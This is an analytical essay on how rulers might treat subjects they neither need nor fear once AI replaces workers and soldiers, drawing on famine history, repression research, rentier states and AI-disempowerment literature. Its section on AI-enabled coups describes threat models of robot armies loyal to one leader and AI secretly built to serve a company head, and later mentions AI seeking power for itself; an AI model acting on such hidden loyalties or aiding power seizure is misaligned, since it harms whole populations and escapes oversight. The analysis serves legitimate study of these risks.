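# Would rulers who neither need nor fear their subjects neglect them or be cruel to them?

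## What it means to be neither useful nor threatening

A ruler whose machines work the farms and factories, fill the treasury and guard the palace would have no need of the people and little reason to fear them. No ruler so far has been in that position. Kings, juntas and ruling parties have all depended on people for soldiers, taxes and obedience, and have had to worry about what those people might do. Advanced AI could remove both the need and the fear. It is an open question whether a ruler would then hurt people, let them starve, leave them alone or look after them.

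People disagree about this partly because they start from different historical examples. Those who think first of secret police tend to expect that a ruler with nothing to fear would have no reason to be cruel. Oil dictatorships suggest a gloomier guess, that a ruler with nothing to gain from people would have no reason to keep them alive. Both guesses concern a ruler who neither needs nor fears the subjects, so it helps to consider need and fear separately before testing either guess.

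Useful subjects are people whose labour, taxes, military service or political support the ruler needs. A farmer who feeds her whole village is not useful in this sense if the ruler draws nothing from the village. Threatening subjects are people who could remove or seriously harm the ruler, or who the ruler believes could, since a government can fear a harmless minority. The Intelligence Curse, a set of essays on what AI may do to the bargain between states and citizens, uses nearly the same two categories. It says powerful actors care about ordinary people either because people bring in a return or because people affect who holds power.

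### Four combinations of use and threat

Rulers tend to exploit people who are useful and pose no threat. King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as his own property from 1885 to 1908 and never visited it. His agents forced villagers to gather wild rubber, took women hostage until the men brought back their quota, and flogged, maimed or shot people when deliveries fell short. Villages rebelled, but no rebellion there could reach a king in Brussels. Being needed gave these people very little protection, and a campaign abroad finally forced Leopold to give up the Congo.

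Rulers are more likely to bargain with subjects who are both useful and dangerous. The usual example is early modern England and France. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, summarizes the many historians who argue that the demand for representation grew out of the crown's attempts to raise taxes. A king who wanted money for a war had to get it from people who could hide it, refuse to hand it over or take up arms, and he could offer them a say in government in return. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but never to pressure for democracy.

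Rulers commonly repress or expel people who threaten them and offer them nothing. In the Ethiopian famine of 1983–85, hunger was worst in the regions with separatist movements. *Famine Crimes in International Law* (Marcus, 2003) reports that the country's foreign minister told an American diplomat at the time that "food is a major element in our strategy against the secessionists." The government also moved hundreds of thousands of northerners to the south-west, many of them by force. Farmers in rebel-held land paid the government little and fed its enemies, so it stood to lose from their survival and gain almost nothing.

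Rulers have had no standard way of treating people who are neither useful nor threatening. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are one small case. They probably number between a few dozen and a few hundred, they make nothing that India wants, and their arrows endanger only people who try to land. India bars visitors and lets the islanders keep the island. This is about as gentle an outcome as one could hope for, but India gives up almost nothing by allowing it, and it is hard to say how the islanders would have fared if they had lived on an oil field.

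### Torment, abandon, ignore, provide

A ruler could treat such subjects in four ways. The ruler could torment them, making them suffer on purpose, either to achieve something else or for its own sake. The ruler could abandon them, withdrawing what they depend on while keeping the land, food or energy they would need to support themselves. The ruler could ignore them, leaving them alone and letting them keep their means of living. Or the ruler could provide for them, keeping them well off while needing nothing from them. Abandoning and ignoring are both forms of neglect, because the ruler allows hardship but does not seek it. Killing can be part of torment or a faster way to clear people off land the ruler wants, so it does not belong to only one category.

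From the palace, abandoning and ignoring might look alike, since in neither does any help arrive. For the people concerned the difference can be life or death, as the Bengal famine of 1943 makes plain. Rice prices rose several-fold during the war. The authorities steered supplies towards Calcutta, where the war effort needed the factory and railway workers, and for months gave the countryside very little. The economist Amartya Sen, who lived through the famine as a boy, later compared how different rural occupations had come through it. Landless labourers were among the worst hit, and peasants and sharecroppers who grew rice were among the least. A labourer's wage suddenly bought a fraction of the rice it used to, while a family with a rice field could eat its own crop. The same government gave both groups the same lack of help. (The line between them also moved, since many smallholders sold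 their plots to buy food and so joined the landless.)

The British had not taken the land of most of those labourers, so Bengal is an imperfect example of abandonment. But it does show how people with nothing to fall back on die when nobody helps them. This is directly relevant to the AI case because most people today are in the labourers' position. They live in towns, own no farmland and depend on wages to eat. A ruler who merely stopped hiring them would take away their means of living, and could not ignore them harmlessly without first giving them some land, energy or capital.

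The answer also depends on whether rulers would want the land and resources their subjects live on. The Intelligence Curse predicts that land, energy, factories and data centres will keep their value in an automated economy, because they help powerful actors reach their goals. If so, rulers would still be tempted to take these things after they stopped needing people's labour. The treatment of people in a valley with a good river would then be a better guide than the treatment of people on North Sentinel Island.

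### Degrees of blame

Neglectful rulers also vary in how guilty they are. Marcus, an American lawyer writing about governments and mass starvation, sorted official conduct into four degrees.

Incompetence is at the bottom of his scale. A hopelessly corrupt or inept government fails to respond to a drought or a price shock, though it may not want anyone to starve. Indifference comes next, where an authoritarian government arguably has the means to help but ignores the hunger. Recklessness is worse. The government's own policies cause the famine, and officials continue them after learning that people are dying. Intent is at the top, the deliberate use of hunger to destroy a troublesome population.

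Marcus counts only recklessness and intent as crimes. He thinks incompetent and indifferent officials, however deplorable their behaviour, usually lack the guilty state of mind that criminal law requires. He argued that the law on genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity already covered these two graver degrees in scattered form, and that states should codify them as crimes against humanity. Lawyers were slow to take up his proposal, and *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025) observes that scholars of comparative politics made more use of it. It is therefore safer to treat the four degrees as a way of classifying governments than as settled law.

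A ruler who neither needs nor fears the population might do things that seem worse than indifference, which is no crime on this scale. Suppose he fences off the farmland for his machines and people outside the fence begin to starve. The fence is his own policy, and if his systems can count every household in the country, he knows the result. If he then leaves the fence up, he has moved from indifference to recklessness. Incompetence would also be a weak excuse for a government with very capable machines. Indifference in Marcus's sense would fit a ruler who leaves people their fields and then does nothing when the rains fail.

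The scale covers famine, meaning hunger that causes widespread death, but leaves out slower deprivation, so a ruler could neglect people for generations and keep them poor and sick without appearing on it. When Marcus wrote, for example, India had not had a famine since 1943 but had one of the largest malnourished populations in the world.

### How AI could remove need and threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, starts from the premise that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so even in a tyranny other people hold some power. Software and robots that could do all these jobs would gradually end the ruler's dependence on them. Workers would be replaced first, wherever machines are cheaper. Forethought cites a rough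 estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could fall below $1 once factories make enough of them. The ruler would then no longer need workers for revenue, because he could tax the machines' owners or own the machines himself. Software could also take over much of the work of officials who collect taxes, keep files and judge claims, since they already do it on paper or screens. Soldiers, who matter most, are probably the hardest to replace.

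Soldiers matter most because a ruler both needs and fears them. Rulers often fall when their soldiers stop obeying. On 22 December 1989, a day after a crowd in Bucharest turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech, the Romanian army changed sides and he fled by helicopter after 24 years in power. An army of machines that took orders from one man would not turn on him like this. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. People planning an uprising have to organise before the police find them, and AI that reads messages and watches cameras could find them early. Forethought adds that a new ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies, whom every earlier dictator has had to keep happy.

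Forethought does not expect AI systems to serve a leader slavishly by default, and thinks there would be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. It worries that leaders will push for personal loyalty, or that a hurried military will buy robots without settling whether they should obey the law or the president when the two conflict. Someone could also build the machines to be secretly loyal to a person other than the ruler, such as the head of the company that made them. The ruler might then fear engineers instead of crowds, but most of his subjects would still pose no threat to him.

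If machines replace workers well before they replace soldiers and police, many people will for a time be useless to the ruler but still able to overthrow him, as people in northern Ethiopia were in 1984. This period may be more dangerous for them than the final state, in which the ruler feels safe.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

So far, AI has reduced the need for people much more in tests than in workplaces. The best test of this is the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, and Hinchcliffe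 (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. He is right to warn against reading this as a share of the world's jobs, because the index leaves out physical work and work that requires a long-standing relationship with a client.

Pay data point the same way but are weaker evidence. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as compensation, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Most of that fall came before today's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told clients that the productivity gains behind the split between pay and profits largely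 predate the AI boom. The labour share also measures how much workers get, not whether employers could do without them, and a company can badly pay even staff it depends on.

Meanwhile, people are still at work. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) puts the American unemployment rate at 4.03% and the share of people of prime working age with jobs at 80.7%. *The Daily Scrape* (Orrell, 2026) describes an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI and executives saw almost no net effect on employment over three years. A government that wanted to clear a square in December 2026 still had to send soldiers or police, who might have refused to go.

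### Income without people: rents and rentier states

No country yet runs on AI income, so the closest test is countries that run on oil. Economists call such income rent, meaning money that does not depend on the population's work. A rentier state lives mainly on rents rather than taxes on its people. Early in the twentieth century, the phrase referred to European states that lent money abroad. Ross credits the economist Hussein Mahdavy with its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help produce it while most only distribute or spend it.

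Oil income fits the definition well. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several of their neighbours have at times drawn more than half of government revenue from oil. Egypt's income from ships passing through the Suez Canal is also a rent, and foreign aid arguably is too. Coffee or cotton exports generally fall outside the definition, because growing a crop takes many workers and the money goes first to private sellers.

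AI income would fit Beblawi's point about the few and the many almost exactly. A government could get it by taxing AI companies at home rather than from abroad, but that seems a minor difference. The larger differences are that an oil ruler still needs human soldiers and officials, who can overthrow him, and that oil runs out, which gives him some reason to train his people for other work. We can therefore learn a good deal from oil states about how rulers treat people they don't need as taxpayers, but much less about how they treat people they have no cause to fear. Even on need alone, the record is mixed. The Intelligence Curse takes oil as a warning that rulers with AI will stop investing in people, but oil has paid for a generous welfare state in Kuwait as well as enriching a small ruling circle in Equatorial Guinea.

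### Extinction as a point of comparison

Some of the possible outcomes might be worse than extinction. A future is worse than extinction if it contains more bad than good overall, so neither one person's wish to be dead nor one person's happiness settles the question.

Researchers who worry about such futures also speak of s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. These overlap with futures worse than an empty world, but the two aren't the same. If a ruler kept the last ten thousand people on Earth in constant pain, that future would be worse than an empty world, yet history has seen suffering on a larger scale. A civilisation spread over many planets could hold more misery than all of history and still, on some ways of adding them up, more good than bad. How long the suffering lasts counts towards both, and AI may prolong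 it, because Forethought thinks that a ruler who seized power with AI's help could keep it indefinitely.

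## The view that cruelty is a tool and ends with the threat

One hopeful view is that rulers jail, torture and kill people mainly to stay in power. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have little reason to continue. Rulers have also used cruelty to force people to work, as Leopold did in the Congo, but a ruler with machines would not need their labor. The best evidence for this view comes from research on when governments use force against their own people.

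### How governments respond to challenges

The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed some forty years of this research in *State Repression and Political Order* (2007). He reported that every statistical study of the question had found that the authorities generally respond with some form of repression when people challenge the status quo. He called this the "Law of Coercive Responsiveness".

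These studies measured repression in two main ways. Some counted events such as arrests, executions and curfews, usually from newspapers. Others used reports from human rights organisations to grade how severe and widespread abuses were in each country each year. Almost all the studies had to use newspapers for data on challenges such as protests and riots, because the human rights reports contained nothing about what dissidents did. Newspapers favour big, short events, so the data are best on open clashes and worst on places where people are too frightened to protest.

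Even so, the result is impressive because it held across different countries, periods and measures. Research on whether repression reduces dissent is much less consistent, with some studies finding that force reduces dissent, some that it provokes more, and some that it has no effect. This slightly weakens the idea that cruelty is a tool, since rulers keep using it without good evidence that it works.

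The law also supports only half of the hopeful view. Governments use more force when people challenge them, but all the governments in these studies could in principle be overthrown, so we have to guess what happens when the danger falls to zero. Some individual countries look encouraging. Franco's Spain held about 270,000 prisoners at the start of 1940, just after the civil war, and about 30,000 ten years later, when hardly anyone could threaten him, but he had executed tens of thousands of opponents in the meantime. Davenport's definition of repression also leaves out hardship from an unequal distribution of resources, so a government could let people starve without repressing them in his sense.

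### Habryka's argument about Putin

Oliver Habryka heads the organisation that runs LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argued that we read too much into the terrible things dictators do. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what someone would want if they were wiser, knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through.

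Habryka's main point is that a dictator who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and hold down the population, whatever he would like to do, and that people who refuse lose power or never get it. We therefore see only rulers who do these things, and can easily conclude that they enjoy it. Habryka doubts that Putin likes faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals, and thinks Putin would stop if he were secure. He also thinks that the climb to power selects mostly for competence. In the discussion below the essay, he guessed that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would mean that hundreds of millions of people are worse.

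Some evidence suggests that dictators hurt ordinary people for reasons that have little to do with hating them. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) describes how Mexican presidents cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated. Economic reforms had threatened the influence of party insiders, and the crackdown reassured them that the president was still on their side. Kaire found that human rights abuses rose in about half of all autocracies after they opened up their economies. A ruler with a fully automated state would have no insiders to reassure, although Kaire suspects that AI is currently giving China's leader new insiders to reassure.

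Habryka's conclusion is about what Putin would want after an enormous amount of reflection, and a real ruler might never do any. But the selection argument doesn't depend on reflection, because a ruler who jails protesters only to stay in power could stop once his power was secure.

### Rulers who enjoy domination or hate contempt

The first commenter on Habryka's essay replied that plenty of people enjoy having power over others, and that terrorising someone gives them a pleasure that admiration does not. Safety would give such a ruler more freedom to be cruel. Another commenter knew winners of scholarships for "leadership potential" who boasted about being cold-blooded killers in business and amateur sport. That is only an anecdote, but it points to a problem with the selection argument. People who hate crushing others will tend to avoid a job that involves it, so those who apply may be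 crueller than average before they start.

Habryka accepts that power and cruelty are correlated to some extent. He replies that a ruler might keep some people to terrorise, but probably wouldn't want more of them as his resources grew. He adds that people love to imagine their enemies as more evil than they are. This may be a good reply if the worry is about the future as a whole, but it would be little comfort to the people within the ruler's reach.

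A ruler with no taste for cruelty might still be unable to bear contempt. In 2016 a Turkish court gave a man a suspended prison sentence for posting pictures that compared President Erdoğan to Gollum, the creature from *The Lord of the Rings*. The man was very unlikely to bring down the government. One could answer that punishing the joke is also a way of keeping power, because people who see others mocking the president learn that they are not alone in being unhappy, which makes a revolt easier to start. On this view, a ruler who feared no revolt could let the joke pass.

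This answer works only for rulers who think about insults strategically, not for those who are merely vain. AI might also make vanity more dangerous. A medieval king didn't know what most peasants said about him, but surveillance good enough to find every plotter would also find everyone who despises the ruler, and he might be hurt to learn how many there were. Habryka thinks that rulers want adoration and that making admirers suffer probably gets them less of it, but a ruler who had just learned what people say about him might not be that sensible.

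### When repression pays

Davenport describes how researchers came to treat repression as a decision, in which leaders weigh the costs and benefits of force against other ways of keeping control. The simplest version is that a ruler represses when

Δp × V > C

Here Δp is how much repression lowers the ruler's chance of losing power, V is how much he values power, and C is what he stands to lose by repressing. *Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) lists the main losses. The ruler has to pay for troops and weapons. Foreign governments may impose sanctions, and violence destroys lives and property that would have produced wealth. The security services may also use their strength to overthrow him.

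Suppose a ruler values power at 1,000 units and has a 10% chance of losing it to a revolt this year. A crackdown would cut that chance to 5%, which is worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units to him. If the crackdown's downsides for him amount to 20 units, he will go ahead. Now suppose that robot guards reduce the chance of a successful revolt to 0.1%, and that a crackdown would still halve it. The crackdown is now worth only 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 units to him, which is less than the 20 units of downsides, so the repression stops, as the hopeful view predicts.

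But AI also makes crackdowns cheaper. If the cost falls from 20 units to 0.1, a crackdown is worth the expense again. The ruler gets five times what he spends, compared with two and a half times when he was in real danger. V might rise as well, because a ruler who could hold power indefinitely would have more to lose. If force costs almost nothing, even a little remaining fear is enough reason to use it.

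Machines make a crackdown easier to carry out, but they don't reduce the ruler's own dislike of hurting people. Suppose he would give up one unit to keep a crackdown off his conscience. This made no difference when the crackdown was worth 50 units to him and took 20 to carry out. When it is worth only half a unit, his dislike is enough to stop him. So the hopeful view can hold even if the ruler has a very little fear, as long as he also has a little decency. In that case, Habryka's guess that most dictators have ordinary human feelings becomes much more important.

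Bove and colleagues built a model that shows the same tension. The ruler first decides how much to spend on force, and the people then decide whether to revolt. They don't revolt if he spends at least a fraction lφ/(1 + lφ) of his wealth (after paying his supporters), where l is how effectively the people can fight him and φ is the share of the wealth that would survive the fighting. If l is zero, he needs no force at all. If l and φ are both 1, he must spend half his wealth. If l then falls to 0.01, he needs to spend only about 1%. But if the same technology has also made him a hundred times richer, that 1% is about twice what he spent before, and he needs the extra force because rebels now have far more to seize. Most of this force would sit idle, since the people are deterred, but they would still live under a larger army than before.

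A ruler could also buy people off. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that represents the owners of capital and has to choose between sharing income with workers and repressing them. Workers compare their wage with what they might gain from a revolt, and each has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is. As automation shifts income from workers to owners, revolt becomes more attractive and the state has to share more to prevent it, but repression costs a fixed share of output. So as capital accumulates, the state tends to switch from sharing to repression, and eventually machines do all the work and the state keeps the workers down by force.

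Acemoglu and colleagues found an exception when the threat of revolt is very weak. A small amount of sharing is then enough to keep people quiet, and the state never needs to switch to repression. A state in this position is quite close to the ruler we are interested in, so the exception gives the hopeful view some support. However, they assume that repression has a large fixed cost because it requires an army trained and willing to suppress protests. In their model, the state is more likely to choose repression when it is cheaper, so robots that don't have to be persuaded to suppress protests would probably narrow the exception.

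### What AI is doing to the price of force

Human soldiers limit how much force a ruler can use because they may change sides, as Romania's did in 1989. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a government can't do too much harm to the people it recruits its forces from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes loyal drones and robots, which would remove both limits. No ruler has such an army yet, so most of the evidence is about surveillance.

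According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has greatly reduced the money and labour that governments need to watch people on a large scale. Police can also use the results to pick out suspects before they have done anything, and those suspects have included protesters and whole ethnic or religious minorities. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a finding that eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria.

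Governments seem to buy these systems in response to threats, as Davenport's law would suggest. MIT News describes a study in which researchers matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought much more facial recognition and many more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Cheaper surveillance may change the kind of cruelty as well as the amount. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled a government and an opposition group that both benefit from new technology, since phones help people organise protests and help the police find the organisers. When the government expects more organising, it tries harder to prevent it, but when the opposition expects more repression, it organises less. The government therefore benefits more, and spying and censorship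 increase while protests become less likely to form. Massacres and mass arrests usually happen after people have taken to the streets, so both could become rarer. Surveillance is still a form of repression, but for most people it would be far better than being shot.

Surveillance may keep people obedient with little punishment. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people in China who know they are being watched tend to police themselves and one another. The effect weakens as they get used to the cameras and reassess the risk of disobeying, so a ruler who relied on it might have to punish someone now and then to remind the others of that risk.

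Iran shows what can happen when prevention fails. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that many women kept defying the code, and that in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. People may be worst off under a government like this one, which has extensive surveillance but is still in danger.

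### Fear that outlasts the danger

Rulers act on the dangers they believe in, and those beliefs can be badly out of date. Davenport mentions the American communist party, which by most accounts behaved quite tamely between the 1930s and the 1960s but still faced severe repression. He thinks the authorities were reacting to the communists' aim of replacing the whole political and economic system. He also notes that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials wrote their harsher treatment of dissent into law and agency routines, where it could easily outlast the original fear.

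*The Death and Life of State Repression*, which Davenport wrote with Benjamin Appel, examines how repression starts and stops, using data on episodes from 1976 to 2006. They found that once repression has begun, governments rarely change course unless something disturbs the ruling group. The most effective disturbance was a move towards democracy. Sanctions, foreign criticism and military intervention did not seem to help end it. These findings count against the view that cruelty ends with the threat, because nothing would disturb a perfectly secure ruler.

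It isn't clear why repression is so persistent. Davenport and Loyle's *The States Must Be Crazy* treats this as a puzzle because the results of repression are so uncertain, and looks for answers in official records of US government action against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group. If repression persists because secret policemen want to keep their jobs, automation might help, since a ruler could switch off machines quickly and they wouldn't lobby for a bigger budget.

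But the ruler would have to be willing to switch off the repression, and that depends heavily on why he is safe. If people can't revolt only because cameras catch every organiser, the danger would return once the cameras were off. He may look safe, but Δp is still large because it compares his current position with what would happen if he stopped, so he has a strong reason to carry on. If his robot guards could hold off any crowd, people could organise freely without hurting him. The hopeful view applies much better to this ruler than to one who depends on constant surveillance.

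Anastasopoulos and Lian say fear might also persist because no system can predict perfectly who is dangerous. In their example, software that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The ruler could ignore the alerts and worry about the ten, or go after everyone flagged and make new enemies. They think better AI will never remove this dilemma.

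The arithmetic is right, but 99% is a low standard. At 99.99% the software would flag about 100 innocent people, and AI could then investigate each of them in detail, work that used to take a room full of analysts. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that people adapt, by using code words or leaving their phones at home, which makes old data a poor guide. A nervous ruler can always find something suspicious. Still, mistakes about who is plotting matter much less if the plotters couldn't succeed anyway.

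### A ruler who knows who is dangerous

If some repression comes from not knowing whom to fear, better information might reduce it. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu studied what happened when Chinese officials got better information. People in dictatorships hide their opinions, Xu notes, so the ruler can't tell the radicals, who might start an uprising, from the moderates, who might join one. The ruler therefore spends money on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps the moderates from joining. Once surveillance reveals the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

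Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases with internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Some places completed the system earlier than others, so Xu could compare changes in spending and arrests between counties that had it and counties that didn't.

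About 40 of some 320 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005. County governments in those prefectures then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than those elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and city districts piloted. Arrests of political activists nearly doubled in these places relative to the rest. The numbers are small, about 0.1 extra arrests per county per year compared with an average of 0.13, and they come from lists compiled by human rights groups, which must miss many cases. But the result held when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

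After the first phase, security budgets in the counties with surveillance rose by about 29 million yuan more than those of other counties, while their welfare budgets rose by about 31 million yuan less. Spending on agriculture also fell behind. Together these shortfalls were bigger than the extra security spending, so the shift of money to the police can't explain all of the shortfall. Xu identified the first 40 prefectures from awards that the ministry gave for good work on the project, so they may have had keener police to begin with. He used several methods to correct for such differences and got similar results, though the size of the effect varied a good deal.

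By 2017 the counties with the new cameras were arresting no more activists than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have caught most of the dissidents, or that the dissidents had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data. The first explanation would fit well with the view that cruelty ends with the threat, since arrests would have fallen once few dangerous people were left to arrest.

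But better information doesn't always narrow the punishment to a few people. Xu also recounts how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004, and distributed the list throughout the bureaucracy. Their earnings later fell by 5%, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Most of them can't have been dangerous as individuals, but a searchable list made it easy to punish them all.

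If Xu is right, Chinese officials provided some welfare for the same reason they arrested activists, to prevent unrest. A ruler who thought this way and learned that nobody was dangerous would have no reason to arrest anyone or to keep paying for that welfare.

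## The view that rulers abandon people they do not need

Like the Chinese officials Xu studied, some British politicians had a selfish reason for welfare spending. When Britain recruited soldiers for the Boer War in 1899, army doctors rejected so many volunteers as unfit that the government later appointed a committee to look into the nation's physical condition. Parliament let councils feed poor schoolchildren in 1906 and required councils to check pupils' health in 1907. Labour politicians had other reasons for wanting school meals, but poor children had been going hungry long before the army ran short of fit recruits.

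On the pessimistic view, ordinary people gained most of what they have from their rulers because the rulers needed them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democracy came from competition between countries, not moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* adds that factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, while governments came to depend on their taxes and willingness to fight. Machines that work and fight would take away all of this leverage.

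Belief in human rights may not last once rulers stop needing their subjects, because the belief may itself depend on need. Woodhouse, in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, takes this idea from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that societies with a complex division of labour treat individual rights as almost sacred because everyone relies on everyone else's work.

The timing of reforms gives the view some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after two years of conscription, though campaigners had been making equally good arguments for it for generations. But New Zealand let women vote in 1893 without wanting them as soldiers, so need can't be the only reason for such reforms.

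### The intelligence curse, step by step

The best-known version of the argument is Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which begins with companies. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that can do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They expect few firms to sack everyone at once. Most would hire fewer juniors, then hardly any, and would start replacing managers too as the systems improved. A firm that refused would lose business to cheaper rivals.

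Wages then fall, because machines have added enormously to the supply of labour. They could fall below what a person needs to live on, since workers would be competing with software that doesn't need food. The money goes instead to whoever owns the land, energy, data centres and AI.

On this view, governments look after the people who fund them. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the moment when ordinary governments' accounts start to look like Saudi Arabia's. A government funded by a handful of AI companies gains nothing from educating people or keeping them healthy, so it cuts schools and hospitals. By then people have no wages and cannot strike, so they depend on charity.

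Drago and Laine argue that a kind government that taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds might fall behind countries that let their companies keep the money. They borrow a historical example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a paper by political scientists. Bronze was scarce, so in the Bronze Age a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell. If AI again lets a small elite win wars without mass armies, countries that spend heavily on everyone else might not survive.

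The weakest step in this argument is the inference that rulers will stop spending on their people once the spending brings no return. Norway has plenty of oil and looks after its people very well. Drago and Laine accept this and attribute it to the strong democracy and honest bureaucracy Norway had before it found oil. They also accept that some autocrats have bought off their people for fear of revolt, but they don't think this would last, because such a ruler would still rather not pay, could go back to using force, and could use AI to spot nearly every plot. Their prediction is therefore bleakest for a ruler who neither needs nor fears anyone.

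Some restatements of this view are exaggerated. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The record of oil states is too mixed to settle whether rulers abandon people they do not need.

### What gradual disempowerment adds

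Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who stop caring about weaker ones. In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could be neglected without anyone deciding to neglect them. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by doing the work, since people who work in a ministry tend to notice what other people need. AI could weaken both kinds of influence.

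Each step might look sensible to the person taking it. A company replaces its staff because software is cheaper, and spends some of the profit on lobbying. The ministry that regulates the company starts drafting rules with AI because officials can't read the company's filings as fast as they now arrive. Voters also get their news, and perhaps much of their companionship, from AI. People can normally use their influence in one area to correct problems in another, as when voters make a government break up a monopoly. That gets much harder if they are losing influence everywhere at once.

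This changes the question about rulers, because they might lose control too. A ruler could go on signing orders for years while understanding less and less of what those orders do. If people then went hungry, appealing to his compassion would not help.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, accepts that a society whose customs starved its farmers would not have lasted long, so the customs that survived kept people productive and therefore alive. It also accepts that much crueller customs could survive if machines did the farming. But the critic thinks these routes to disaster still require AI systems that don't do what people want, and worries more about AI that seeks power for itself. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it offers much less reassurance to the subjects of a dictator whose machines obey him perfectly.

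The idea has since spread well beyond AI researchers. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) quoted one researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". The best recent objection comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which points out that in these scenarios every reaction makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. But real people respond to what they expect. Depositors who think a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money, and workers who think they will soon be useless may strike while a strike still hurts. Jedlička thinks some of the biggest disruptions could come from people expecting advanced AI, not only from AI itself.

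If he is right, fewer countries will end up with a ruler who needs nobody. But his objection doesn't address what such a ruler would do. Rulers can also look ahead, and one who expects a last great strike has a reason to buy robots early.

### Why a ruler would pay for schools

The intelligence curse rests on an older argument by the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he discussed Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the early twentieth century who had helped to defeat a roaming army of bandits. Feng taxed people heavily, yet they seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson argued that a bandit passing through takes everything, because someone else will steal whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and takes a share every year loses money if people stop planting, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. He even pays for things like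 roads and public order that help them produce more.

Suppose a ruler takes 30% of everything his subjects produce, and a dollar of schooling adds $4 to their output. He gets back 0.30 × $4 = $1.20, so he pays for the school. Now suppose AI does most of what educated people used to do, and the same dollar adds only $1 to output. He gets back 30 cents and stops paying. In general he spends another dollar only if

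t × ΔY > 1

where t is the share he takes and ΔY is how much output the dollar adds. At a 30% share, the dollar has to add more than $3.33. Raising taxes won't save the school once the addition is down to $1, because a ruler who took everything would only get his dollar back.

The ruler's other income doesn't appear in this condition. If he receives R from oil or data centres, his subjects produce Y, and he spends s on them, he is left with R + tY − s. Spending another dollar changes tY and s but not R. A ruler with $10 billion from data centres therefore loses the same 70 cents on each extra dollar he spends as a ruler with $10 million. The richer ruler would find the loss easier to bear if he cared about his subjects, but the argument assumes he doesn't.

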